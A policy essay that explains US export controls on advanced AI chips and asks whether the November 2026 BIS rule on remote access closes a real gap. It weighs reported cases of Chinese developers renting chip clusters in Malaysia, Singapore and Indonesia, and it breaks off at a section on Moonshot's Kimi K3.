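# Do limits on renting AI chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other third countries close a real gap in US export controls?

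## AI chips, export controls and rented computing power

Advanced AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind artificial intelligence at very high speed. The best known are Nvidia's H100 and its newer Blackwell line. Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to ship chips of this class to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on license applications, and for most of that time its default has been to deny them.

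A Chinese company could still rent the same chips by paying a data center in Malaysia or Singapore to run its work on them over a network. The industry calls this cloud computing, and the regulatory term is remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026, requires licenses for much of that business. Supporters say the rule closes a gap in the controls. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of what the chips do and what the older rules covered.

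### Training, inference and why the chips come in thousands

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. Training finds the weights by running a batch of text through the model, measuring how far the output was from the right answer, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeating with the next batch. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both consist mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and an AI chip does a huge number of these operations at once.

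A single chip is still far too small for a large model. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI released in 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so its weights alone do not fit on four H100s, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. Time is a harder limit than memory. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one chip at that speed would need nearly ten years. A thousand chips would need three and a half days if they shared the work perfectly.

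Chips training a model together never share the work perfectly, because they depend on one another. Each handles part of the data or part of the model, and they must exchange results at every step before continuing. A slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. Nvidia therefore sells the H100 with dedicated links that carry 900 gigabytes a second between chips, about seven times the speed of the standard connection inside a server, and with a further network to join servers together. A large training run needs thousands of chips close together for weeks or months. Inference, which means running a trained model, is less demanding. One server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for many large models, and an operator with more users can add servers wherever there is power for them.

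Training is the stage that most needs a large cluster, and it produces a file of model weights. When training ends, the developer can copy that file to a data center in China and serve users from there on weaker chips.

The size at which a cluster becomes a concern is less clear. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, considers a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan judges that number enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That judgment applies to the frontier of 2026. By the arithmetic above, 2,300 chips only as fast as the H100 could repeat the GPT-3 training run in under two days at their theoretical peak.

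### Measuring a chip

BIS separates advanced chips from ordinary ones mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. The bureau set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second. Manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the results comparable. If a chip's results still differ between bit lengths, the highest one is used.

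The strictest category covers data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. A chip reaches that threshold at 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also qualifies if it has a TPP of at least 5.92 per square millimeter of silicon. Without this density test, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips.

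NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a regular pattern. BIS counts performance without sparsity, so the formula uses half that figure, 1,979. Multiplying by 8, for the 8-bit operations, gives the H100 a score of 15,832, a little over three times the threshold. The 16-bit figures give the same result (about 989.5 × 16).

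TPP can be added across chips, so a thousand H100s have a total TPP of about 15.8 million. This makes it a convenient unit for measuring whole data centers. BIS already requires license applicants to state the total TPP of the chips they want to ship, according to the regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile.

### How the controls work

Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the end use. Any one of these can be enough to require a license.

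The controlled item is the chip, or a server containing it. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. The most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is outside the group, so the chip rules name it separately. Controls on users work partly through the Entity List, a register of companies and institutions that need a license for goods others can buy freely. End-use controls depend on what the item is for. For example, BIS has had a control since 2022 on chips that will go into supercomputers in China.

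A license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. The application for an AI chip license must include a purchase order, and BIS will generally approve no more than the quantity ordered. BIS also announces in advance whether it expects to approve applications (a presumption of approval), expects to deny them (a presumption of denial), or will decide case by case with no presumption either way.

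Many of these duties depend on knowledge, which in export law includes having reason to know a fact. A seller therefore can't avoid them by ignoring warning signs, which BIS calls red flags. When red flags appear, the seller has to look into who the customer is and what the chips are for. If doubts remain, the seller should ask BIS for advice or apply for a license.

US export controls would achieve little if they stopped at the US border, because Nvidia's chips are mostly made in Taiwan. The controls reach abroad in two ways. The first is that they still apply when an item is resold. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. US law therefore applies when a Malaysian dealer sells a controlled server to another buyer in Malaysia.

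The other device, the foreign direct product rule, brings a foreign-made chip under US jurisdiction if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. In the original January 2025 text of *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures*, BIS wrote that making chips above its thresholds is "extremely challenging" without US technology, software and tools. If so, the US can claim authority over nearly all advanced AI chips worldwide, though it may not know where they are.

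### What BIS has controlled since 2022

The rule of October 7, 2022 required a license to send chips above a set performance level to China. BIS said it imposed the rule because it expected China to use AI models trained on such chips to improve weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. A year later, it concluded that some chips just outside the limits could train models nearly as well. Nvidia's H800, designed for the Chinese market, was one of them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the thresholds to cover these chips and extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, but not to Malaysia or Singapore.

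In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Meanwhile, BIS had somewhat loosened its policy on direct sales to China by moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

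The headquarters test is the most important part of the 2023 rule for the rental question. Suppose a Shanghai company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, and the subsidiary orders H100s for a data center it is building in Malaysia. Neither country was on the list of restricted destinations, so a control based on destination alone would have allowed the order. Since November 17, 2023, the order has needed a license because the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country. BIS's 2024 version of the regulation gives nearly the same example, a cloud provider headquartered in China but located in a third country. The foreign direct product rule also applies worldwide when the chip is for a company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, according to the legal briefing *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

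Some exporters were unsure whether the test still applied after the AI Diffusion Rule ended. In guidance of May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that it applied to every destination outside the United States. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which the bureau updated in June, added that the test covers servers and other equipment containing the chips.

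The test applies to the company the chips are for, which was usually taken to mean the company acquiring them. Under that reading, if a Malaysian-owned operator bought the H100s, kept them in its own building and sold computing time to the Shanghai company, the test did not cover the arrangement because no Chinese company had acquired the chips.

### Where a Chinese developer can get computing power

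Four sources are open to a Chinese AI developer.

It can import chips under license, in whatever types and quantities Washington approves and Beijing allows in.

It can buy Chinese-made chips. Tan reports that Beijing has pushed technology companies to use more of them and that Chinese suppliers have few to spare for customers abroad. US controls on chipmaking equipment are partly meant to keep the supply of Chinese chips small.

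Smuggling is one way to obtain restricted chips. It is a deliberate form of diversion, which means moving a lawfully exported chip to a user or country that isn't allowed to have it. BIS conceded in January 2025 that its controls had "not entirely prevented" diversion and described persistent attempts to evade them through intermediaries and shell companies.

A Chinese company can also rent chips offshore, meaning outside mainland China, including in the United States. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably do rent there, though the evidence is thin. He suspects they prefer third countries because US agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

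These sources can partly replace one another. A developer that loses its rented cluster may bid for more domestic chips or turn to a smuggler. Inference is easier to move because it can run on small, scattered servers, whereas a large training run needs another big cluster. The number of rented chips that a rule cuts off is therefore an upper limit on the developer's loss, which could be much smaller.

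### What would make it a real gap

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), welcomed the November 2026 rule as an important step that showed America was serious about closing loopholes "China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The press release from BIS (2026) said the rule should ensure that nobody can circumvent existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. Both statements rest on the argument that it makes no sense to forbid the sale of a chip and allow the sale of its output. The logic is hard to fault, but an inconsistency in the law can exist for years without doing any harm. Calling this inconsistency a "gap" implies four further claims that evidence could confirm or refute.

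Limits on renting AI chips in third countries close a gap in US export controls only if the renting was previously lawful. If Chinese companies were renting chips in violation of existing rules, the problem was enforcement, and a new rule adds little unless it makes violations easier to find or punish.

For the gap to be real, Chinese developers must have used rented chips for work that the controls aim to prevent. BIS worries about them renting chips in Malaysia to train a frontier model, not to recommend videos to shoppers in Jakarta. Counting rented chips doesn't distinguish between these uses.

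For the gap to be real, rented computing power must have let developers do more than they could have done with licensed, domestic and smuggled chips. That depends on how much computing power they rented, how much they had at home, and how quickly one could replace the other.

Finally, the rule can close the gap only if it can stop these rentals. That may be difficult because the chips are in foreign data centers whose owners earn money from the customers the rule targets, and a customer can hide its parent company. A license requirement also doesn't affect model weights that have already been copied out of the data center. Existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to obtain their licenses, so there is very little evidence yet of what the rule has changed beyond what Washington formally requires.

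## Why renting the chips abroad was lawful

US export law governs exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Renting out a computer is none of these, because the chip stays in Malaysia while a customer in Shanghai sends it data and gets results back. Export controls therefore generally did not cover remote access unless a controlled item also moved, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

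### What BIS told the cloud industry

In a January 2009 reply to a written inquiry about cloud computing, BIS advised that supplying computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." A provider therefore had no general duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It also did not count as the exporter of whatever the customer computed and took home, such as a trained AI model.

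The opinion still treated a provider as an exporter if it also sent the customer controlled software or technical data. A US person also needs a license for any service that the person knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS held that cloud computing could be such a service. But this rule applies only if the person knows about the weapons work, and the inquiry had described providers as not seeing what their customers ran.

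BIS applied the same reasoning to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A customer abroad who runs a program on an American server without downloading it sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software has left the country. BIS applied this even to foreign governments using encryption programs they could not have downloaded freely.

BIS wrote these opinions to answer particular questions, and the law firm Latham & Watkins cautions in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) that BIS never intended them as a comprehensive set of rules for the cloud. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might bring different obligations, and it wrote both opinions years before it controlled any AI chip. The industry still relied on them. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries'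 Remote Access*, cloud companies have for nearly twenty years built their compliance operations around the idea that computing power is not an export.

### The arrangement step by step

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company orders H100 servers for a data center near Kuala Lumpur. The shipment is an export or a reexport, so US law applies to it. But until November 2026, BIS enforced no license requirement for Malaysia as a destination.

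The headquarters test still applied, so the operator buying the chips could not be Chinese or have a Chinese parent, and the seller had to check who owned it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) therefore advises exporters to trace a buyer's ownership up to its ultimate parent.

Once the servers were running, the operator could sell time on them to a company in Shanghai. No item moved, so the sale needed no license. The law did not forbid the Shanghai company from being the customer, so it did not need a shell company or a false name.

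When training finished, the customer could copy the weights to China. BIS never enforced the controls on model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule.

Legality depended on who acquired the hardware. An operator could still break the law, for instance by sending the customer controlled technology with the computing time, or by using American staff on work they knew was for a weapons program. But ordinary commercial renting was lawful on the usual reading. The law firm Wiley states this without qualification in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule's assertions about the legality of some past deployments as "contestable".

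### Attempts to change it by regulation

The Commerce Department first tried to learn who was renting. In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), BIS proposed requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (companies that rent out servers on which customers run their own software) and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also report customers who used the service for large AI training runs, and the Commerce Secretary could prohibit or set conditions on customers from certain jurisdictions, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

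The proposal came from a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and was separate from export controls. It therefore avoided the problem raised by the 2009 opinion, since it did not depend on calling the service an export. That separate basis also limited its reach. It did not cover a Malaysian company that owned its servers and resold no American provider's service, which is the kind of company the rental question is mainly about.

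The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to restricting rentals. It limited many countries to importing 790 million TPP each, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The quotas limited the total stock of chips in a country, regardless of who rented them.

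For some shipments to close US partners, the rule also required the buyer to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a list of approved destinations. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that this included giving access through infrastructure as a service. Above 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment. The rule would therefore have restricted renting without having to call it an export, because BIS would have imposed the restriction as a term of the chip's sale.

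In May 2025, as it abandoned that rule, BIS warned in guidance that supplying chips to train an AI model could require a license if the parties knew that the model was for a company based in China, another D:5 country or Macau, and that it was intended for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The requirement came from the regulations' existing "catch-all" controls, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. These controls apply to otherwise unrestricted transactions when the parties know of a prohibited use or user.

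The guidance therefore warned sellers but did not stop companies from renting chips abroad. A company training a general-purpose chatbot in Johor would usually give the data center's operator no reason to suspect a weapons program. The model may later be useful to an army, but that possibility falls well short of knowledge that it will be.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to change the statute since 2024. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act that September, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler of New York reintroduced it in April 2025. The House passed it 369 to 22, in a vote that Latham & Watkins dates to January 12, 2026.

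The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as the Congressional Record prints it, would add remote access to the list of things the government can control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It defines remote access as access to an item under US jurisdiction:

- by a foreign person,
- through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud service,
- from somewhere other than where the item is,
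- if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

The bill covers access that is purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent, but it leaves the standard for criminal guilt unchanged. It applies to those who provide access as well as those who use it, so it covers both sides of a rental.

Passing the bill would not by itself make any rental unlawful, because BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a license. Those regulations could cover only large clusters of AI chips, or much more.

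The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), S. 3519, has the same title but a considerably narrower text. Republicans Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons introduced it in December 2025.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| User | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in one of these countries |
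| Item | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| Service | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

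Even a cosponsor, Representative Michael Baumgartner, confused the two definitions during the House debate. He told members that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from those four countries, which is the Senate's definition. The House text covered any foreign person, including, for example, a bank in Frankfurt.

The change from "could pose" to "has demonstrated" may matter as much as the shorter list of countries. The House version would let the Secretary act on a predicted risk, while the Senate version seems to require one that has already been demonstrated. Its examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build. With general-purpose models, that kind of evidence may be available only after training is over and the weights are in China.

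*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues that the Senate's definition of cloud services is too narrow. The definition includes infrastructure as a service, in which a developer rents bare servers and installs its own training software. It leaves out platform as a service, in which the provider manages the machines and the software environment and the developer supplies its code and data. A developer could train the same model on the same chips either way. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition, including any managed service for developing, training, fine-tuning or running a model.

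The objection is strong because the chips do the same arithmetic under either contract, and a provider that lost customers to a license requirement would have good reason to start offering a managed platform.

A drawback of widening the definition further is that BIS could decide which foreigners may use American chatbots. The House text appears to cover software as a service too, meaning finished programs that people use over the internet, and that would include chatbots. IAPS points to a case where it was already unclear whether export controls covered such use. The Commerce Secretary informed Anthropic by letter that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals, and Anthropic shut off access to them. The letter covered sending or taking a model out of the United States "in any manner". Under the 2014 opinion, using hosted software is not an export,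 so it is doubtful that the letter's wording includes answering a foreign user's question from an American server.

Freshfields gave the bill a "meaningful chance" of becoming law on July 30, 2026, while it was waiting for a Senate vote, and thought it might pass as part of the annual defense authorization bill. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers had moved earlier in July to put three other China-related export measures into the defense bill. These appear to be the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts.

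### Did BIS need a new law?

McCormick, who supports the Act, has said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trains a model on chips it reaches remotely. The advocacy group FDD Action, another supporter, makes the same claim in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Tan disagrees, at least about data centers abroad. He thinks BIS has always been able to restrict what they rent out by putting conditions on the licenses for the chips they import, but chose not to.

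Much of this disagreement arises because McCormick is talking about the rental of the chip and Tan is talking about its sale. BIS has said in its own opinions since 2009 that the rental service is not subject to its regulations, which supports McCormick. But the sale is plainly an export, and BIS can limit what a buyer does with an exported item.

Under the 2009 opinion, the regulations could still apply to a computer used to provide a cloud service, although they did not cover the service itself. At the time, a license exception let companies send certain computers abroad without a license, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS advised that this condition still applied to a computer if its new owner used it to provide a cloud service.

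BIS has also used the method for AI chips. Its January 2026 Federal Register rule on direct sales to China makes approval depend partly on whether the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote access.

License conditions have weaknesses as a substitute for a statute. BIS can attach them only to a license or a license exception. Most shipments to Malaysian or Singaporean operators required neither, so BIS would first have had to create a license requirement, as it tried to do in the AI Diffusion Rule. A condition on new sales also doesn't by itself cover servers that an operator already has. Conditions can also be hard to apply to cloud services. In 2009 BIS dropped its access condition for cases where a provider spread work across many machines and nobody could tell which ones a given user had reached. Large AI clusters may be easier, because a customer often reserves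 a known block of chips for months, but a condition tied to individual chips is still hard to apply when a service pools them.

The Act would let BIS license the rental itself, even of chips delivered years ago, without having to find a sale or transfer to regulate. That is a considerable advantage for a government that wants to control an existing rental market. But BIS already had some power without the Act, and the November 2026 rule used it to regulate exports and transfers of chips to data centers, which is close to the route Tan described in May. McCormick's statement is therefore right about the rental but misleading about what BIS could do overall.

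If BIS could have acted earlier, the gap abroad was partly a policy choice. Tan suspects that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. He also suggests they may have waited because open access keeps customers for American technology and preserves the threat of cutting it off, which Washington can use only once. Tan is inferring these reasons, as neither administration has officially given them, but they fit a policy that stayed the same under two presidents.

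### Renting inside the United States

The argument about conditions works only for chips that go abroad. When an American cloud company buys Nvidia chips for a data center in Virginia, no export takes place. Tan notes that the same is true if the buyer is the US subsidiary of a foreign company. Either way, BIS has no export license to which it could attach a condition. If a customer in Shanghai then rents the chips, that is still not an export under the 2009 opinion. For chips that stay in the US, the Act's supporters therefore have a much better case that BIS lacks the power it needs.

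The location of the chips matters here, regardless of who owns the cloud company. An American company that ships servers to its own data center in Malaysia is exporting them, so BIS can set conditions on the shipment. The company also remains a US person, so the ban on knowingly assisting weapons work still applies to it abroad. A Malaysian-owned operator with no American staff is subject to US law mainly because of its chips.

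The US government has other ways to deal with American cloud providers. The 2024 customer-identification proposal was aimed at them. US intelligence agencies can also collect information from them about foreigners abroad under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Tan counts this as a possible reason to keep such rentals legal, though he says the value of the intelligence is unknown. In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Its sponsors presented it as giving companies legal clarity.

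Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would cover chips in the United States and abroad. Tan thinks it makes sense to cover both, because limiting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The official summary of BIS's November 2026 rule describes the new restrictions as applying to "overseas data centers". A Chinese developer that loses a cluster in Johor could therefore look for one in Virginia, where it would face closer surveillance but generally no license requirement.

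## The evidence that Chinese models are trained in Southeast Asia

Chinese developers could lawfully rent advanced chips abroad, but it is harder to establish whether they trained important models on them, because outsiders can't easily tell what a rented cluster is being used for. Most of the public evidence comes from newspaper investigations that rely on anonymous sources, although companies and officials have confirmed parts of it.

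### Data goes out, weights come back

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers worked for a Chinese AI developer that had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center and planned to train a model on them. Huang and Lin (2025) reconstructed the trip in the Wall Street Journal article *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, using accounts from people involved and a corporate registry document.

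Engineers in China first spent more than eight weeks optimizing the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be difficult once the data had left the country. They decided to fly the drives out because sending that much data over the internet could take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes about 74 days on a 100-megabit connection and about a week on a gigabit connection. A developer with a faster connection might therefore not need to carry drives, though Chinese data law can be another reason to do so.

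In Malaysia, the engineers fed the data into the rented servers. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. The results were about one percent of the size of the data they had taken to Malaysia, or less. A 400-gigabyte file would take about nine hours to send over the same 100-megabit connection, so the engineers could have sent the weights over the internet instead of carrying them. Once the weights are in China, the developer can run the model on Chinese-made chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* points out.

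The developer also tried to hide its activity. It first used the data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, after Nvidia and its vendors began to audit the end users of their chips more strictly, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead, which both thought might trigger less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers split the drives between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs, after packing them all in one piece of luggage on an earlier trip.

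On the usual reading of US law, a Chinese customer did not need any of this. The motive is more likely commercial, because a data center that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment has reason to avoid awkward questions about its customers, even if they are acting lawfully.

This is good evidence that a Chinese developer trained models in Malaysia. The people who described the trips were involved in them, and the registry document confirms that the Kuala Lumpur company existed. But Huang and Lin don't name the developer, the model or the type of chip, so outsiders can't check how good the result was.

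We can still roughly estimate the most computation the run could have used. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so there were probably about 2,400 chips in all. The run lasted three months at most, since the Journal published its report in mid-June. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they could have done about 25 times the computation used to train GPT-3. That is enough to train a serious model, but probably not one at the 2025 frontier, because Tan considers a cluster of about the same size, with faster chips, far too small to train a new frontier model.

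Tom's Hardware made the operation look much bigger by assigning 80 terabytes to each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. Huang and Lin's wording gives 80 terabytes as the total for all the drives, or about 1.3 terabytes each, which is an ordinary size.

The Malaysian government did not confirm the story. A few days later, its trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry added that Malaysian law did not treat servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods and that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions".

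Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, has described the same route in general terms. He told Asia Times that Chinese companies can't import the chips but can export their data, train the model and "import it back". He is well placed to know because he also sits on the board of DayOne, a former GDS subsidiary with data centers in Singapore, Johor, Batam and Bangkok. But he has an interest in the trade continuing, and he named no customer.

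Huang and Lin found other Chinese customers. A Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers in Malaysia that the data center had meant for an American cloud company. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that lined up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia and then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers to rent to them. Ooi spoke on the record, so his account is unusually solid evidence of a rental market with Chinese demand, though it doesn't show what the customers used the servers for.

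### Qwen and Doubao

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest AI developers, were training their latest large language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. The report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge. Alibaba makes Qwen, a family of models that developers around the world download and adapt. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes Doubao. Over the previous year, Qwen and Doubao had become among the world's best-performing language models, so this claim matters more to the case for the November 2026 rule than any count of rented servers.

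The two people said that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. The timing is plausible because Chinese companies lost a lawful supply of Nvidia chips that month, and in May the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which might have prevented them from renting chips abroad.

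Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated, so the arrangement did not trigger the headquarters test. A data-center operator in Singapore called training there "an obvious choice" and said it was "all legally compliant".

The report gives no site, chip count or contract value, and it does not specify which versions of Qwen or Doubao the companies trained abroad or how much of the training took place there. Building a large model involves many small experiments, one very long run on general data, and then shorter rounds of adjustment. A company that did only the experiments in Johor would be training abroad in some sense, but losing access to Johor would set it back far less than if it had done the long run there.

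Some of the work must still be done in China. Chinese technology companies are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to customize a model there if they use a Chinese client's own data to do it.

Later accounts made the claim more specific. The Financial Times described Singapore and Malaysia as places where data centers had boomed on Chinese demand, but it placed the training in Southeast Asia without naming a country. Tom's Hardware then wrote that the leases were with operators based in those two countries. Tan also strengthens the claim, writing that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied" on rented Southeast Asian chips for their most advanced models. That may be true, but the two people are not reported as saying "primarily".

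Neither company answered the Financial Times' questions, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the report (*China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips*, 2025).

The same article also reports that Chinese companies use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China, and that Alibaba and ByteDance both want a larger share of the global cloud market. Some of the chips Chinese companies rent are therefore used to answer users' requests or run other companies' software rather than to train models.

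### ByteDance in Malaysia and INF Tech in Indonesia

Two other cases include chip counts and the names of the companies renting out the chips. Compared with the report on Qwen and Doubao, they are stronger evidence that Chinese companies rent powerful chips, but weaker evidence that those companies use the chips to train leading models.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as NVL72 racks, which link 72 chips each, for a total of about 36,000 chips. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani would buy it from Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, and would own and operate it.

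At 16-bit precision, a Blackwell chip in one of these racks has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100. The whole installation would therefore match roughly 90,000 H100s, easily enough to train a leading Chinese model.

In March, however, most of it was still a plan. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeats the Journal's condition, "if the plan goes through". An Aolani spokesman said that the company was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware, one twenty-fifth of the planned amount. Under an older arrangement, Aolani had been leasing servers with H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. The figure of 36,000 chips therefore overstates the computing power that ByteDance had from the plan in spring 2026, because Aolani had not yet installed most of them.

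Nvidia said that the export rules are designed to let companies build and run clouds outside controlled countries. Aolani said that it followed all the rules and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. These statements show that neither company regarded this kind of business as something to deny, but they are about legality and don't reveal what ByteDance runs on the machines.

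The Journal reported that ByteDance wanted the new capacity for AI research and development outside China and to meet rising demand from its customers around the world. Either use could fill a large cluster. ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Its international products include the chatbot Dola and the video maker Dreamina, and generating video takes a lot of computing power. So the Malaysian cluster might train the next Doubao, or it might mostly generate short videos for users outside China.

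ByteDance was also in talks to use more than 7,000 Blackwell B200 chips at a data center in Indonesia, but talks are even weaker evidence that it trains models there.

A smaller Indonesian case did go ahead. Tom's Hardware, citing another Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up in Tan's example, gained access to Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Journal traced the hardware from Nvidia to Aivres in California and then to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company that rents the computing power to INF Tech. The installation has 32 racks of 72 chips each, 2,304 in total, and cost about $100 million.

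INF Tech works on AI for finance and health, and Tan says the cluster is for training systems for financial and scientific applications. This is one of the clearest reported cases of training on rented chips in Southeast Asia, because the customer, the company renting out the chips and the supplier are all named. But there is little sign that INF Tech was building a model to rival the best American ones. The security argument against this rental therefore depends on what else a scientific model could do, or on who else might use the cluster.

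The same kind of contract exists outside Southeast Asia. Tan reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips.

### Where Moonshot trained Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc 2026), it scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Moonshot had trained K3 on rented chips in a third country, supporters of the November 2026 rule would have the example they need.

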